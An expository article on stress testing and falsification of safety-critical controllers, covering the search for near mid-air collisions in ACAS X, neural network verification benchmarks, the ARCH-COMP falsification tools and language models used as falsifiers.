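Large passenger and cargo aircraft must carry a collision avoidance system. It tracks nearby aircraft and, about 20 to 40 seconds before a possible collision, gives the pilot an advisory, such as "do not climb" or "climb at 1,500 feet per minute". It can then strengthen the advisory to 2,500 feet per minute or reverse it. The systems on the two aircraft exchange messages so that their advisories don't send both aircraft in the same vertical direction.

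The older system, TCAS, follows rules that engineers wrote. For its successor, ACAS X, engineers set penalties for collisions and unnecessary alerts, had a computer work out the best advisory for each situation, and stored the results in tables. Both systems use the same inputs and outputs, so ACAS X can directly replace TCAS. The US standards body RTCA accepted ACAS X in September 2018.

A near mid-air collision occurs when two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. *Adaptive Stress Testing* reproduces the figures below from simulations by MIT Lincoln Laboratory. The first row covers about six million encounters, and the others cover 293,101.

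| Measure | TCAS | ACAS X |
|---|---|---|
| Near mid-air collisions per 10,000 encounters | 2.18 | 1.74 |
| Alerts, counted by aircraft | 252,656 | 121,267 |
| Encounters in which the aircraft crossed in altitude | 3,196 | 1,582 |
| Reversed advisories | 1,029 | 556 |

Random testing of ACAS X produces about one near collision per 5,700 encounters. Millions of runs can measure that rate, but they are an inefficient way to study the failures themselves. Collecting 100 examples would take about 570,000 encounters, and cases in which ACAS X fails but TCAS would have succeeded are rarer still. The designers needed to know how the remaining failures happened and which were most likely.

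### The search as a decision process

Adaptive stress testing treats the simulator as a Markov decision process, the usual mathematical framework for reinforcement learning. The state includes the positions and speeds of the aircraft and everything the avoidance systems have stored. At each step an agent picks an action, and the probabilities of the possible next states depend only on the current state and that action. The agent is an adversary whose actions are the disturbances, while the controller, which is usually the agent, is part of the simulator.

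In the ACAS X tests, the disturbances were changes in airspeed, vertical speed and turn rate that the pilots made on their own initiative. Once a pilot began to follow an advisory, the adversary could still vary airspeed and turn rate but not vertical speed.

The disturbance model gives a probability p(x | s) for each disturbance x in each state s. The probability of a whole sequence is the product of these values over all its steps, and the goal is to find the failing sequence with the largest product. The adversary receives the following rewards:

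- log p(x | s) for each disturbance
- a fixed bonus if the run ends in failure
- −d if the run ends without failure, where d is the miss distance, the closest the aircraft came to each other

The program uses the miss distance to judge which of two safe runs came closer to failing. Reinforcement learning maximises a sum, so logarithms are used to turn the product into one. A logarithm always rises with its argument, so the sequence with the largest sum of logarithms also has the largest product.

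In a three-step toy example, one aircraft is flying 300 feet above another, and they will pass each other after the third step. At each step the upper pilot stays level (probability 0.7), drifts down 100 feet (0.25) or dives 200 feet (0.05). The run is a failure if the aircraft are less than 100 feet apart when they pass. The bonus is 100, and d is the gap in feet at that moment.

| Upper pilot's actions | Gap | Sum of logs | End reward | Total | Probability |
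|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level, level, level | 300 ft | −1.07 | −300 | −301.07 | 34.3% |
| Level, drift, drift | 100 ft | −3.13 | −100 | −103.13 | 4.4% |
| Drift, drift, drift | 0 ft | −4.16 | +100 | 95.84 | 1.56% |
| Level, drift, dive | 0 ft | −4.74 | +100 | 95.26 | 0.88% |
| Level, dive, dive | 100 ft | −6.35 | −100 | −106.35 | 0.18% |

A failure occurs only when the total descent is exactly 300 feet. A pilot who dives twice avoids failure by being at least 100 feet below the other aircraft when they pass. Seven of the 27 possible sequences fail: three drifts, and the six orderings of level, drift and dive. The bonus gives all seven a higher score than any safe sequence, and the logarithms rank three drifts highest among them.

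The bonus and the distance penalty must be large compared with the logarithms. With a bonus of 1 and the distance in nautical miles, three level steps would score −1.12 and three drifts −3.16, so the program would select an uneventful flight. The reward also doesn't depend on how badly a run fails. By contrast, falsification usually searches for the run with the lowest robustness value, the margin by which it meets a requirement, regardless of how probable that run is.

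### Searching with random seeds

In the toy problem, the program can read the state and choose a drift directly. It could not do this with ACAS X, because the FAA supplied the prototype as compiled software and the researchers could not read or set its stored values. They controlled only the simulator's random numbers.

A pseudorandom number generator turns a starting number, the seed, into a series of numbers that look random, and the same seed always gives the same series. If the adversary sets a seed before each step, that seed determines the disturbance. Replaying the same list of seeds from the start reproduces the whole encounter, including the hidden values, so the list can replace the state.

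The researchers chose the seeds by Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of the lists tried so far. Each node in the tree is a list of seeds, and each branch adds one more. Every round starts the encounter afresh and goes through these steps:

1. At a node already in the tree, draw a new random seed if the node has fewer than k × N^α seeds, where N is the number of visits to it.
2. Follow the seed with the highest value of Q + c√(ln N / n). Q is the average reward that followed this seed in earlier rounds, and n is the number of times the program has tried it. A seed with n = 0 goes first.
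3. On reaching a list that is not in the tree, add it and finish the encounter with random seeds.
4. Add up the rewards, update Q for each seed along the path, and save the list if it has the best total so far.

With the researchers' settings of k = 0.5 and α = 0.85, a node with 100 visits has about 25 seeds and one with 2,000 visits has about 320. Without this limit, the program would draw a new seed on nearly every visit and could not identify the promising seeds.

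The square-root term directs the program towards seeds it has rarely tried. The researchers set c to 100. At a node with 100 visits, a seed with four tries gets an extra 107 points and a seed with 25 tries gets 43. The program picks the less-tried seed unless its average reward is more than 64 points below the other's.

This method requires very little access to the simulator, but it can't take a promising turn and make it slightly tighter, because neighbouring seeds are unrelated. One may produce a left turn and the next a climb. The program can only make more random draws at that point, and each draw comes from the disturbance model at its natural probability.

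### What the search found

The two-aircraft tests used 100 starting situations that were likely to lead to a near collision, generated by a statistical model based on US radar data. Both aircraft carried a prototype of ACAS X with noise-free sensors. The pilots obeyed every advisory, five seconds after the first one and three seconds after any later one. Each search ran 2,000 simulated encounters of up to 50 steps. The searches found near collisions from 18 of the 100 starting situations.

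In the three-aircraft tests, the aircraft flew towards a common point about 40 seconds away. The program searched 1,000 encounters from each of 100 starts and found a near collision from 25 of them. For the remaining starts in both sets, the researchers could not tell whether a near collision was impossible or the program had missed it.

Tree search and random sampling also ran for equal computing time on a laptop. Tree search found more near collisions the longer it ran, while random sampling found none. This is good evidence that tree search finds them faster, but we cannot tell how much faster from a count of zero.

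In several of the two-aircraft failures, the aircraft crossed in altitude while a pilot was still reacting. In one example, ACAS X issued a climb advisory to one pilot, which was presumably sensible when issued. By the time the pilot responded, that pilot's aircraft was below the other and climbed towards it. ACAS X then reversed the advisory, but the correction came too late because of the pilot's delay. The aircraft were also turning towards each other, which left less time. Most of the failures had several such causes.

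Other failures needed stranger behaviour. In one, an aircraft turned at about one and a half times the standard rate while the other descended fast. In others, pilots manoeuvred sharply against the advisory before obeying it, or a level aircraft suddenly climbed or dived towards another just before they passed. The researchers considered such flying very unlikely in real operations. The sudden manoeuvres are probably even rarer than in the model, because the simulator left out the traffic alerts that warn pilots of nearby aircraft before any advisory. ACAS X could guard against them by intervening earlier, but pilots would then receive more unnecessary advisories.

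The three-aircraft tests exposed a flaw in the coordination messages, which the systems exchange in pairs. Normally, an aircraft that receives conflicting messages from the other two stays level while they climb or descend around it. In these encounters, all three received conflicting messages, so they all held the same vertical speed and closed in on each other. Tests with two aircraft could not have revealed this flaw, because the conflicting messages come from two other aircraft. The developers already knew about the problem, and the TCAS and ACAS X teams were both working on it. The program found it without any hint, which is good evidence for the method.

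*Adaptive Stress Testing* gives a probability density of 5.3 × 10⁻¹⁸ for the example in which the aircraft crossed during the pilot's delay, and 5.8 × 10⁻⁷ for one of the coordination failures. Because speeds and turn rates vary continuously, these figures are densities for exact sequences, not the chances of the events. They depend on the units, the number of aircraft and the number of steps. Measuring turn rates in radians instead of degrees, for example, would multiply the density by the same factor at every step, which could change whether a short failure ranks above a long one. Densities are safest for comparing failures of equal length in the same kind of encounter.

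### ACAS X against TCAS

The researchers looked for encounters in which one system fails and the other does not by running two simulators side by side, one with each system, on the same seeds. The adversary received the usual rewards for making the tested system fail. For the other system the signs were reversed, so a failure subtracted the bonus and a wide miss added points. The total reward also included the log probabilities of both runs. The researchers searched 2,700 starts with each system in the tested role and kept the ten best paths from each set.

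| | ACAS X tested, TCAS as baseline | TCAS tested, ACAS X as baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Paths kept | 27,000 | 27,000 |
| Paths with a near collision | 28 | 39 |
| Starts that produced them | 10 | 22 |

This agrees with the random simulations, in which ACAS X was also safer, and the researchers found that reassuring. Comparing the number of starts is better than comparing the number of paths, because paths from the same start may be minor variations of one failure. If both systems were equally vulnerable, a split at least as uneven as 10 to 22 would occur about one time in 20. The result supports the larger simulations but would be weak evidence by itself.

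ACAS X avoids many unnecessary alerts by waiting longer, which can leave too little time when aircraft are climbing or descending very fast. In one example, two aircraft were moving vertically towards each other at more than 70 feet per second. ACAS X issued advisories to level off, but the aircraft crossed altitudes before the pilots could do so. It then strengthened the advisories in the same directions, which brought the aircraft back together. In the same encounter, TCAS issued no advisory and the aircraft passed without a near collision.

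In one of the TCAS failures, two aircraft approached almost head-on at the same height. TCAS issued its advisories just as they crossed in altitude, so obeying reduced the gap. It then reversed the advisories, but the aircraft crossed again before the pilots reacted, and the new manoeuvres led to a third crossing and a near collision. As with the rudder reversals on Flight 587, a delayed response kept prompting corrections that came too late. The errors may have started with the measurements, because neither TCAS nor ACAS X measures the other aircraft's vertical speed directly. Both estimate it from altitude readings in 25-foot steps, and TCAS uses a simpler filter that lags more. In this encounter, ACAS X chose a direction slightly earlier and kept to it.

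The researchers reported their results to the development team, and the results became part of the case for certifying ACAS X. The results apply to development versions, not the final system.

### From aircraft to ships

Tree search has to start again for each new encounter. Later researchers have often trained a neural network as the adversary so that they can reuse what it has learned. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* does this for ships. Its simulator joins separate models of the hull, engine, rudder and autopilot, and the adversary cannot observe some of their internal values. The network keeps a memory of earlier observations, from which it can infer some of these hidden values.

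In earlier ship tests, an adversary that adjusted another ship's motion at short, fixed intervals could produce jerky, unrealistic courses. The researchers therefore let the adversary choose only waypoints. It can set a new waypoint when its ship reaches the previous one, and each waypoint must bring the ship closer to its destination. A first version with one adversarial ship found only near-collisions. The 2026 version controls two ships, and its reward favors intercepting the ship under test and discourages abrupt course changes.

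The collision avoidance system under test is deliberately simple. It ranks the other ships by how soon and how closely they will pass and how fast they are approaching, then responds only to the most dangerous one by halving the throttle and turning a fixed angle to the right. It can therefore fail when two ships arrive together.

The researchers report that the trained adversary works across different encounters, improves with further training and still works on another version of the avoidance system. This would make the adversary useful for comparing successive versions of a product. The results are weaker evidence that the method can find unknown flaws, because the researchers knew about the one-ship limit before they started.

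### How much the most likely path tells a designer

Which failure is most likely depends on the disturbance model. In the toy problem, suppose the upper pilot stays level with probability 0.8 instead of 0.7 and drifts with probability 0.15 instead of 0.25. Three drifts then have a probability of 0.34 per cent, while level, drift and dive has a probability of 0.6 per cent and becomes the most likely failure. The aircraft tests had the same weakness, because their model left out traffic alerts and so made sudden manoeuvres look too likely. Even if its probability is wrong, the sequence still makes the controller fail in the simulator, and engineers can replay it, ask pilots whether it is plausible and repeat the search with another model. It is more serious if the model gives a real behaviour zero probability, because the search will never try it.

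A search that returns only the most likely failure can also miss a more common kind. In the original toy problem, three drifts is the most probable failing sequence, at 1.56 per cent. But the six sequences made up of one level, one drift and one dive have a combined probability of 5.25 per cent, so most failures involve a dive. An engineer who saw only the top result would fix the less common kind of failure. Searching from many starting points or keeping the ten best paths reduces this problem, although the ten paths may be nearly identical. The engineer can also fix the first failure and search again.

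A system's failure rate includes every failing sequence, not only the most likely one. The toy system fails in 6.8 per cent of runs, more than four times the probability of its most likely failing sequence. The 18 successes in 100 aircraft searches don't give a failure rate either, because each success came from thousands of attempts to cause a near collision. Measuring the rate requires a different method, such as importance sampling, which researchers use for automated driving.

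### What a proof about the network covers

Formal verification, unlike a search, aims to prove that a system meets a requirement for every input in a stated range. A standard test problem for such methods comes from ACAS Xu, a version of ACAS X for drones. It uses 45 small neural networks that approximate the system's tables. Each network has 300 neurons in six layers. It takes five numbers that describe the positions and motion of the two aircraft and scores each of five turning advisories. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score.

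The neurons are of a common type called ReLU, which passes on a positive number unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. A two-neuron network shows how a program can prove something about infinitely many inputs. Its output is

y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1)

and the task is to prove that y is never negative when x lies between 0 and 2. The first neuron's value is between 0 and 2, and the second's is between 0 and 1. Subtracting these ranges gives a y between −1 and 2, which does not settle the question. The program then splits the input range in half. For x from 0 to 1, the second neuron is always zero, so y is between 0 and 1. For x from 1 to 2, the first is between 1 and 2 and the second between 0 and 1, so y is between 0 and 2. Neither half allows a negative y, which completes the proof. The leading tools calculate tighter bounds than these, but they also split the problem when the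 bounds are too loose.

A requirement for the aircraft networks might be that the network never reports "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports how 13 tools did on ten such requirements. Four applied to all 45 networks and six to a single network each, giving 186 problems. On some of these, the original runs had taken days or never finished. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 within the limit of 116 seconds per problem, proving the requirement in 139 cases and finding an input that violated it in the other 47.

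A proof is only as reliable as the tool that produces it. Three other tools gave wrong answers or invalid counterexamples on these same 186 problems, although one did so because of a late bug in how it reported its results. Ladner and colleagues' long-term goal is for tools to supply proofs of their positive results, which another program could then check.

The 139 proofs show that the network's scores meet a condition for every situation in a certain range. They cover single decisions, not what happens to the aircraft afterwards. This matters in encounters like the one in which the aircraft crossed during the pilot's delay. Even if a system were proved always to tell the higher aircraft to climb, the aircraft could still collide because the higher one had become the lower one before its pilot reacted.

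A proof about a whole encounter has to track the sensors, the pilots' delays and the motion of both aircraft from one decision to the next. After each step, the verification program must enclose all possible positions in a simple region. This region is usually slightly too large, and the excess can build up until the region includes collisions that could never happen. Researchers have applied formal methods to ACAS X, but *Adaptive Stress Testing* notes that they often had to simplify the models or check only parts of the system.

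For small systems, a proof about one step can cover a run of any length. If every state in a safe set leads to a state in the same set, a system that starts there can never leave. One of the competition's other benchmarks tests this property on 12 networks that include both the controller and a model of the machine. Three tools solved all 12 problems, proving the property in six and finding counterexamples in the other six. But these machines have only two to six state variables, fewer than an encounter between two aircraft whose pilots respond after a delay.

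Even a complete proof would need an assumption about the other pilot. A pilot who dives at the last moment can hit another aircraft whatever avoidance system it carries, so no system can guarantee that a collision never happens. The proof has to exclude some manoeuvres, and deciding which ones are improbable enough to ignore requires a disturbance model, just as the search does.

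## Benchmark controllers: searching for inputs that violate a requirement

The search on ACAS X looked for the most probable failure, so it needed a disturbance model. Falsification needs only a written requirement and an allowed range for each input. Any input sequence within those ranges that violates the requirement is a counterexample. Engineers can use the counterexample to correct the controller or, if it is learned, to retrain it.

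Researchers compare their search programs in ARCH-COMP, a yearly competition that uses a shared set of simulated machines. The set includes a car with an automatic transmission, as well as a levitating magnet and a steam condenser that are both controlled by neural networks.

### From a requirement to a number

The competition's requirements are written in signal temporal logic, a formal language for statements about signals over time. It joins simple comparisons, such as "speed below 120", with "and", "or" and "not", and with time limits such as "always during the first 20 seconds". Every formula has a robustness value, ρ, which is positive when a run meets the requirement and negative when the run violates it. *Optimal Control-Based Falsification of Learnt Dynamics via Neural ODEs and Symbolic Regression* (Kötz, Sjöberg and Åkesson, 2026) gives the usual rules for calculating ρ, and the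 last row of this table follows from them.

| Requirement | Robustness value |
|---|---|
| Speed below 120 at time t | 120 − speed(t) |
| Not A | −ρ(A) |
| A and B | min(ρ(A), ρ(B)) |
| A or B | max(ρ(A), ρ(B)) |
| A at every time from a to b | the minimum of ρ(A) over that period |
| A at some time from a to b | the maximum of ρ(A) over that period |
| If A, then B | max(−ρ(A), ρ(B)) |

"Always" takes the minimum because a single bad moment breaks the requirement, and "at some time" takes the maximum because one good moment is enough to meet it.

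*Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak, 2026) works through an example with the automatic transmission. The model car starts from rest, and its speed must stay below 120 for the first 20 seconds. The robustness value is therefore 120 minus the highest speed in that period. The program sets the throttle, as a percentage, at seven points over 50 seconds. The brake stays off in both runs of the example.

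| Throttle settings | Highest speed in the first 20 s | Robustness value |
|---|---|---|
| 100, 100, 100, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 119.6 | 0.42 |
| 100, 100, 100, 100, 100, 100, 100 | 120.2 | −0.21 |

In the first run, the car passes 120 shortly after the 20 seconds end, which the requirement allows, so only the second run is a counterexample. A pass-or-fail test would give the first run the same result as a run in which the car never moved. The value of 0.42 shows that the first run came close to violating the requirement, so its input is worth varying.

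The minimum and maximum can also hide progress. Under another requirement, if the engine stays below 3,000 rpm for 30 seconds, the speed must stay below 35 for the first four seconds. To violate it, the car has to reach 35 quickly while the engine stays slow. Suppose the engine peaks at 3,400 rpm and the speed at 30. The "if" part has a value of −400 and the "then" part a value of 5, so the value of the whole requirement is max(400, 5) = 400. If the next run raises the speed to 40 with the same engine peak, the value is max(400, −5), which is still 400. The higher speed doesn't affect the value until the program also brings the engine's peak down to about 3,000 rpm. Researchers call this the scale problem because it arises when a formula combines quantities of very different sizes.

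Requirements about gears cause a different difficulty. One requires the transmission to stay in first gear for 2.5 seconds after shifting into it. Because a gear is a whole number, the robustness value stays constant, for example at 0.5, across wide ranges of inputs and then jumps. Within such a range, the program cannot use the value to find which direction leads towards a failure.

### From an input signal to a few control points

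A throttle signal has a value at every instant, which is too many values for a program to search. The tester therefore picks a few moments, called control points. The program chooses the values at those moments, and a fixed rule fills in the rest. In the example above, the throttle has seven control points 8.3 seconds apart, the brake has three 25 seconds apart, and smooth curves connect each signal's points, so ten numbers define the whole 50-second drive.

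The curves also explain why the two runs differ within the first 20 seconds, although their first three throttle settings are the same. The third control point is at 16.7 seconds and the fourth is at 25. In the first run the throttle starts closing at the third, so the car has less power for the last 3.3 of those 20 seconds.

This simplification excludes many sequences. With brake points 25 seconds apart, no choice of values can produce a one-second tap on the brake. The sensor spikes on Qantas Flight 72 each lasted less than a second, and the first officer of Flight 587 made five pedal movements in seven seconds. A program with control points five seconds apart could not generate either sequence.

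The rule for filling in the signal between control points can also affect whether a search finds a violation. The competition has two input formats. In the free format, each team chooses its own control points and curves within broad limits. In the step format, the signal stays constant between fixed moments and then jumps. Ψ-TaLiRo, a toolbox from Arizona State University, uses smooth curves in the free format. One of its search methods found no violation of the first-gear requirement in ten attempts with those curves, but found one in every attempt with steps, after about ten simulations on average.

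Giving the search more freedom over the inputs does not always produce a better test, as the levitating magnet benchmark shows. A neural network controls the current in a coil to hold the magnet at a target position between 1 and 3. Whenever the magnet is further from its target than 0.005 + 0.03 × target, it must return to within that tolerance in two seconds and stay there for one second. For a target of 2, the tolerance is 0.065. Kötz and colleagues let their program change the target every 0.2 seconds, giving 200 values in a 40-second run. The failures it found rely on changing the target so often that the magnet never has time to settle. This looks more like a gap in the requirement than a flaw in the controller. The competition's free format requires at least three seconds between jumps in the target, which matches the two seconds for returning plus the one second for staying.

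Kötz and colleagues found such failures within four rounds of their method and compare this with the competition's results. The results are not directly comparable, because only the other programs had to respect the three-second spacing or were limited to three constant targets per run.

### How the programs choose the next input

The simplest program picks every input value at random and ignores the robustness value. All the others use earlier results to decide what to try next.

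Simulated annealing makes a small random change to the current input and keeps it if the robustness value falls. If the value rises by Δ, it keeps the change with probability exp(−Δ/T), where the "temperature" T decreases during the search. With Δ = 0.5, that probability is 61 per cent at T = 1 and 0.7 per cent at T = 0.1. Early in the search, the program can therefore move away from an input that no small change improves, while later it accepts almost only improvements. The tool ATheNA combines this method with hints that an engineer writes for each requirement. For the speed limit of 120, the hint rewards a high throttle and a low brake.

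Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model, usually a Gaussian process, to the results so far. The model predicts the robustness value of each untested input and estimates the uncertainty of that prediction. The program then picks an input with either a low predicted value or high uncertainty. The method needs fewer simulations but works less well as the number of control points grows.

Other programs build a surrogate, a fast approximation of the machine, and search that instead. When they find an input that seems to cause a failure, they run it on the original simulator. If it doesn't cause a failure there, they add the run to their data, improve the surrogate and search again. ARIsTEO uses a simple equation as its surrogate and FlexiFal uses a decision tree. Kötz and colleagues train a neural network on the machine's motion, convert it into a formula, and use an optimiser to calculate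 the worst input for that formula.

ForeSee uses Monte Carlo tree search over the parts of the requirement, whereas the tree in the ACAS X tests consisted of random seeds. It selects one part at a time and searches for an input that violates it, which reduces the scale problem because rpm and speed are not added together. CRLFal uses reinforcement learning. During the run, its network chooses each input value based on the machine's behaviour so far, and it receives a reward at each step according to how much the current behaviour contributes to a violation. GLLMPro gives a large language model a description of the requirement and the earlier results, and prompts it for new inputs.

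*ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) gives the results of all these tools. The results differed greatly on the speed limit of 120 with inputs in the step format.

| Method | Runs that found a failure, out of 10 | Mean simulations in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 0 | – |
| Simulated annealing with hints (ATheNA) | 0 | – |
| Surrogate equation (ARIsTEO) | 0 | – |
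| Bayesian optimisation (Ψ-TaLiRo) | 5 | 1,132 |
| Tree search (ForeSee) | 8 | 473 |
| Reinforcement learning (CRLFal) | 10 | 31 |
| Language model (GLLMPro) | 10 | 1 |

The Bayesian result looks worse than it is, because that program had to share one budget of simulations among all ten transmission requirements.

Random sampling fails here because the counterexample is in a corner of the input space. In the smooth format of the worked example, six of the ten values affect the first 20 seconds, four for the throttle and two for the brake. Suppose the car breaks the limit only if the four throttle values are in the top 5 per cent of their range and the two brake values are in the bottom 5 per cent. A random draw then has a 0.05⁶ chance of success, or about one in 64 million. ATheNA's hint directs the search towards the right corner, but small random changes rarely bring all six values close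 enough to it.

Random sampling would do much better if it chose only extreme values. Kötz and colleagues start their search this way, setting each control point at random to its lowest or highest allowed value. All six values are then right with probability 1/2⁶, so this method would find an input that breaks the speed limit in 64 simulations on average, without using the robustness value. Uniform random sampling is therefore a weak baseline for any requirement that a car violates at full throttle.

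### The 2026 competition

Eight tools took part in 2026. The test models were the transmission, an engine's fuel control, the magnet, the condenser, a column of five cars, an F-16's ground collision avoidance system, a pacemaker and five synthetic models. Each team ran its own tool on its own computers, ten times per requirement with up to 1,500 simulations per run, and submitted the inputs that had caused failures. The report's first author replayed these inputs with a separate program, which checked that they were within the allowed ranges and actually violated the requirements. The results for Ψ-TaLiRo came from the previous year because its team submitted no new ones.

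Khandait and colleagues do not name a winner because no tool was best in every case and many covered only some of the requirements. Some tools also need adjusting for each problem. ATheNA's engineers had to work out how each model behaves to write their hints, and the simulation counts do not include that effort.

On the levitating magnet, the ranking depended on the input format. This table gives the mean number of simulations before a failure.

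| Method | Free format | Three constant targets |
|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 39 | 277 |
| Simulated annealing with hints (ATheNA) | 198 | 53 |
| Surrogate equation (ARIsTEO) | 25, but only 3 of 10 runs succeeded | 129 |
| Tree search (ForeSee) | 73 | 127 |
| Bayesian optimisation (Ψ-TaLiRo) | 367 | 76 |
| Language model (GLLMPro) | not run | 158 |

Every run found a violation except seven of ARIsTEO's in the free format. In that format, random sampling was faster than every optimiser that succeeded in all ten runs, but with three constant targets it was the slowest method. If each random input violates the requirement with probability p, finding the first violation takes 1/p draws on average. The results therefore imply that about 2.6 per cent of the free inputs violate the requirement, compared with 0.4 per cent of the inputs with three targets. This is plausible, because the free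 format allows more jumps in the target, and each jump is another chance for the magnet to settle too slowly. When violations are that common, an optimiser that explores carefully around its first results wastes simulations.

Ten runs are too few to settle close rankings. The standard error of random sampling's mean is about a third of the mean, or 12 simulations in the free format. Random sampling's lead over simulated annealing and Bayesian optimisation is too large to be chance, but its lead over tree search could be chance. The teams could also choose different curves and control points in the free format, so the table's results reflect those choices as well as the search methods.

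How well random sampling works depends on the requirement. Widening the tolerance from 0.03 to 0.04 times the target makes the requirement easier to meet, so failures become rarer. In the free format, only tree search still found them, in nine of ten runs and after an average of 326 simulations.

The steam condenser was harder, and no tool in the 2026 competition reported an input that violated its requirement. A recurrent neural network, which keeps a memory of earlier inputs, controls the condenser while the steam flow varies between 3.99 and 4.01. The pressure must stay between 87 and 87.5 from 30 to 35 seconds after the start.

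Failures do exist, however. *ARCH-COMP 2025 Category Report* (Khandait, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) reports that a tool called FReaK found one in all ten of its runs, after 45 simulations on average, and the validation program confirmed all ten. No other tool that tried had found one. FReaK fits a surrogate with linear equations, calculates every state the surrogate could reach, and solves for the input that violates the requirement most. It can therefore combine many small changes in steam flow that each have little effect alone. FReaK did not enter in 2026, so the lack of failures found that year reflects which tools took part. Nobody ran random sampling on the condenser in the free format in 2025, so no comparison with it is available there.

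### Why validation rejected some real failures

The validation program did not confirm every claimed failure, for several unrelated reasons.

One tool, FalCAuN, gave wrong results for some runs. To make its search possible, it represents the machine as a finite set of states and observes it only at fixed moments, five seconds apart for the column of cars. This simplification can produce false violations. One requirement for the cars is that at every moment in the first 65 seconds, a five-second stretch with a gap of at least 8 between the last two cars must begin within the next 30 seconds. FalCAuN reported a violation in all ten runs, but it did not check what happened between its observations.

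On the fuel-control model, the validation program rejected some inputs that did cause failures. The throttle angle had to stay below 61.2 degrees, and the required file format rounded values just under that limit to exactly 61.2, which put them out of range.

In the magnet results, the checking program rejected several failures reported by ARIsTEO and ATheNA, but people who inspected them by hand in 2025 found them correct. The program's developer had not joined that year's competition, and the organisers had no time to find the error in the program. The same results were still unconfirmed in 2026. The program did not support the F-16 or the synthetic models. A failure may therefore be unconfirmed because it is false, because the program is wrong, or because the program does not support the model. Automatic checking is still worthwhile, because it exposed the errors in FalCAuN's results.

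### Language models as search programs

In September 2026, Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues presented LLM-Falsifier, which uses a language model instead of an optimiser. Its prompt contains the requirement, the names and ranges of the inputs, and the ten most recent attempts. For each attempt, it lists the robustness value, samples of the machine's output, and the moment that determined the value. In the near miss above, that moment is 20 seconds, when the car reached 119.6. The model returns one new input, the simulator runs it, and the loop repeats until the robustness value is negative.

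The researchers tested LLM-Falsifier on 21 requirements in the free format, using OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, and inserted their results into the 2025 competition's rankings. They ranked tools by the number of successful runs, then by the mean number of simulations. LLM-Falsifier came first on 14 requirements, including two ties. On six of them, it found a failure with its first simulation in all ten runs. An optimiser could do that only by luck, because it has no information before its first simulation.

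| Requirement | LLM-Falsifier: successful runs, mean simulations | FReaK in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Speed below 120 for 20 s | 10, 1.0 | 10, 4.8 |
| Limits on speed at low rpm (three combined) | 10, 3.1 | 10, 6.4 |
| Stay in first gear for 2.5 s | 0 | 10, 8.7 |
| Magnet settles, tolerance 0.03 | 1, 97.0 | 10, 2.0 |
| Magnet settles, tolerance 0.04 | 0 | 10, 30.9 |
| Condenser pressure | 0 | 10, 45.1 |

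The researchers stopped each LLM-Falsifier run after 100 simulations to save money, whereas the competition allows 1,500. This cap can lower the tool's success rate but cannot improve its rank, because tools are ranked first by the number of successful runs. The cap does not explain the weak results on the two neural-network controllers, since FReaK needed far fewer than 100 simulations on each. Random sampling, at the success rate it achieved on the magnet, would succeed in about 93 per cent of runs under the same cap, whereas LLM-Falsifier succeeded in one of ten.

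Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues attribute the tool's failures to violate the first- and fourth-gear requirements to plateaus in the robustness value. But the second- and third-gear requirements have the same plateaus, and the tool violated both in every run. The smooth input curves probably contributed, since random sampling alone, in the competition's step format, violated the first-gear requirement after about 20 simulations and the fourth-gear requirement after 48.

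### Whether descriptive names give an unfair advantage

The word "throttle" gives a language model information that a numerical optimiser has to discover by trial and error. Another model, gpt-oss-20b, broke the speed limit on its first attempt, and its printed reasoning was that it needed high throttle and low brake. To measure how much such information helps, the researchers gave a smaller model, GPT-5 nano, a prompt that contained only numbered inputs and robustness values. It needed 25 simulations on average to break the speed limit and failed in one of ten runs. With the input names and the formula added, it succeeded in every run and needed 1.4 simulations on average.

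The experiment added the names and the formula together, so it can't separate their effects. A formula helps even without names, because it shows which output must go up or down and when. A better test would keep the formula but replace the names with neutral labels or swap the labels of throttle and brake. This would also show whether the models remember the benchmark. Researchers have published work on this transmission model since 2015, so its known failures may be in their training data.

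Some of the first-attempt successes did not depend on names. One magnet requirement restricts the target to between 1.95 and 2.05 and describes how the magnet should move in the first three seconds. The smaller model found a violation on its first attempt in every run, even with the prompt that had no names and no formula. An obvious guess, such as the middle of each range, probably violates the requirement. On one complicated requirement for the column of cars, adding the names and formula cut the smaller model's successes from ten runs to five. On that same requirement in the step format, GLLMPro, which uses the larger GPT-5, succeeded in seven of ten runs, after 251 simulations on average, while random sampling succeeded in all ten after an average of 37.

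Using the input names is fair if the aim is to find failures, since an engineer would know which input is the throttle. ATheNA's hints supply similar knowledge, yet its search did not find an input that broke the speed limit. But anyone who has driven a car would try full throttle first, so finding this failure is weak evidence that a language model can find failures that engineers have overlooked. On Flight 72, for example, the sensor names would not have suggested testing two spikes 1.2 seconds apart.

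The method is also slow. With GPT-5 mini, each attempt on the transmission took about 82 seconds. On one of the low-rpm speed limits, random sampling needed 74 attempts and LLM-Falsifier needed 3.3, which took about four and a half minutes, so random sampling is faster unless a simulation takes more than about four seconds. Language models are most useful for detailed simulators that need minutes or hours per run.

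### What an unsuccessful search proves

Random sampling gives a clear bound even when it finds no failure. For the speed limit of 120, 15,000 random simulations produced no failure, so by the 3/n rule, at most about 0.02 per cent of the inputs in that format violate the requirement, at 95 per cent confidence. This bound measures a share of the input space. A driver who holds the pedal down breaks the limit, and full throttle throughout is a tiny part of that space but may be common on a real road.

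Guided searches do not provide even this bound, because each input depends on the earlier results and the draws are no longer independent. They can also miss failures that exist. On the condenser, several programs each ran up to 15,000 simulations without finding a failure, while FReaK found one in a few dozen.

Part-X, another method in the Ψ-TaLiRo toolbox, is meant to combine a guided search with a bound on how much of the input space fails. It divides the space into regions, runs some simulations in each, and fits a Gaussian process to each region's results. It uses these fits to classify each region as safe, failing or undecided. It then splits the undecided regions and repeats the process, using up to 2,000 simulations. Finally, it estimates the failing share of the whole space, with lower and upper bounds at 95 per cent confidence. On the condenser in the step format, the upper bound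 was 0.0027 per cent. Two thousand random simulations without a failure would give a looser upper bound of 0.15 per cent.

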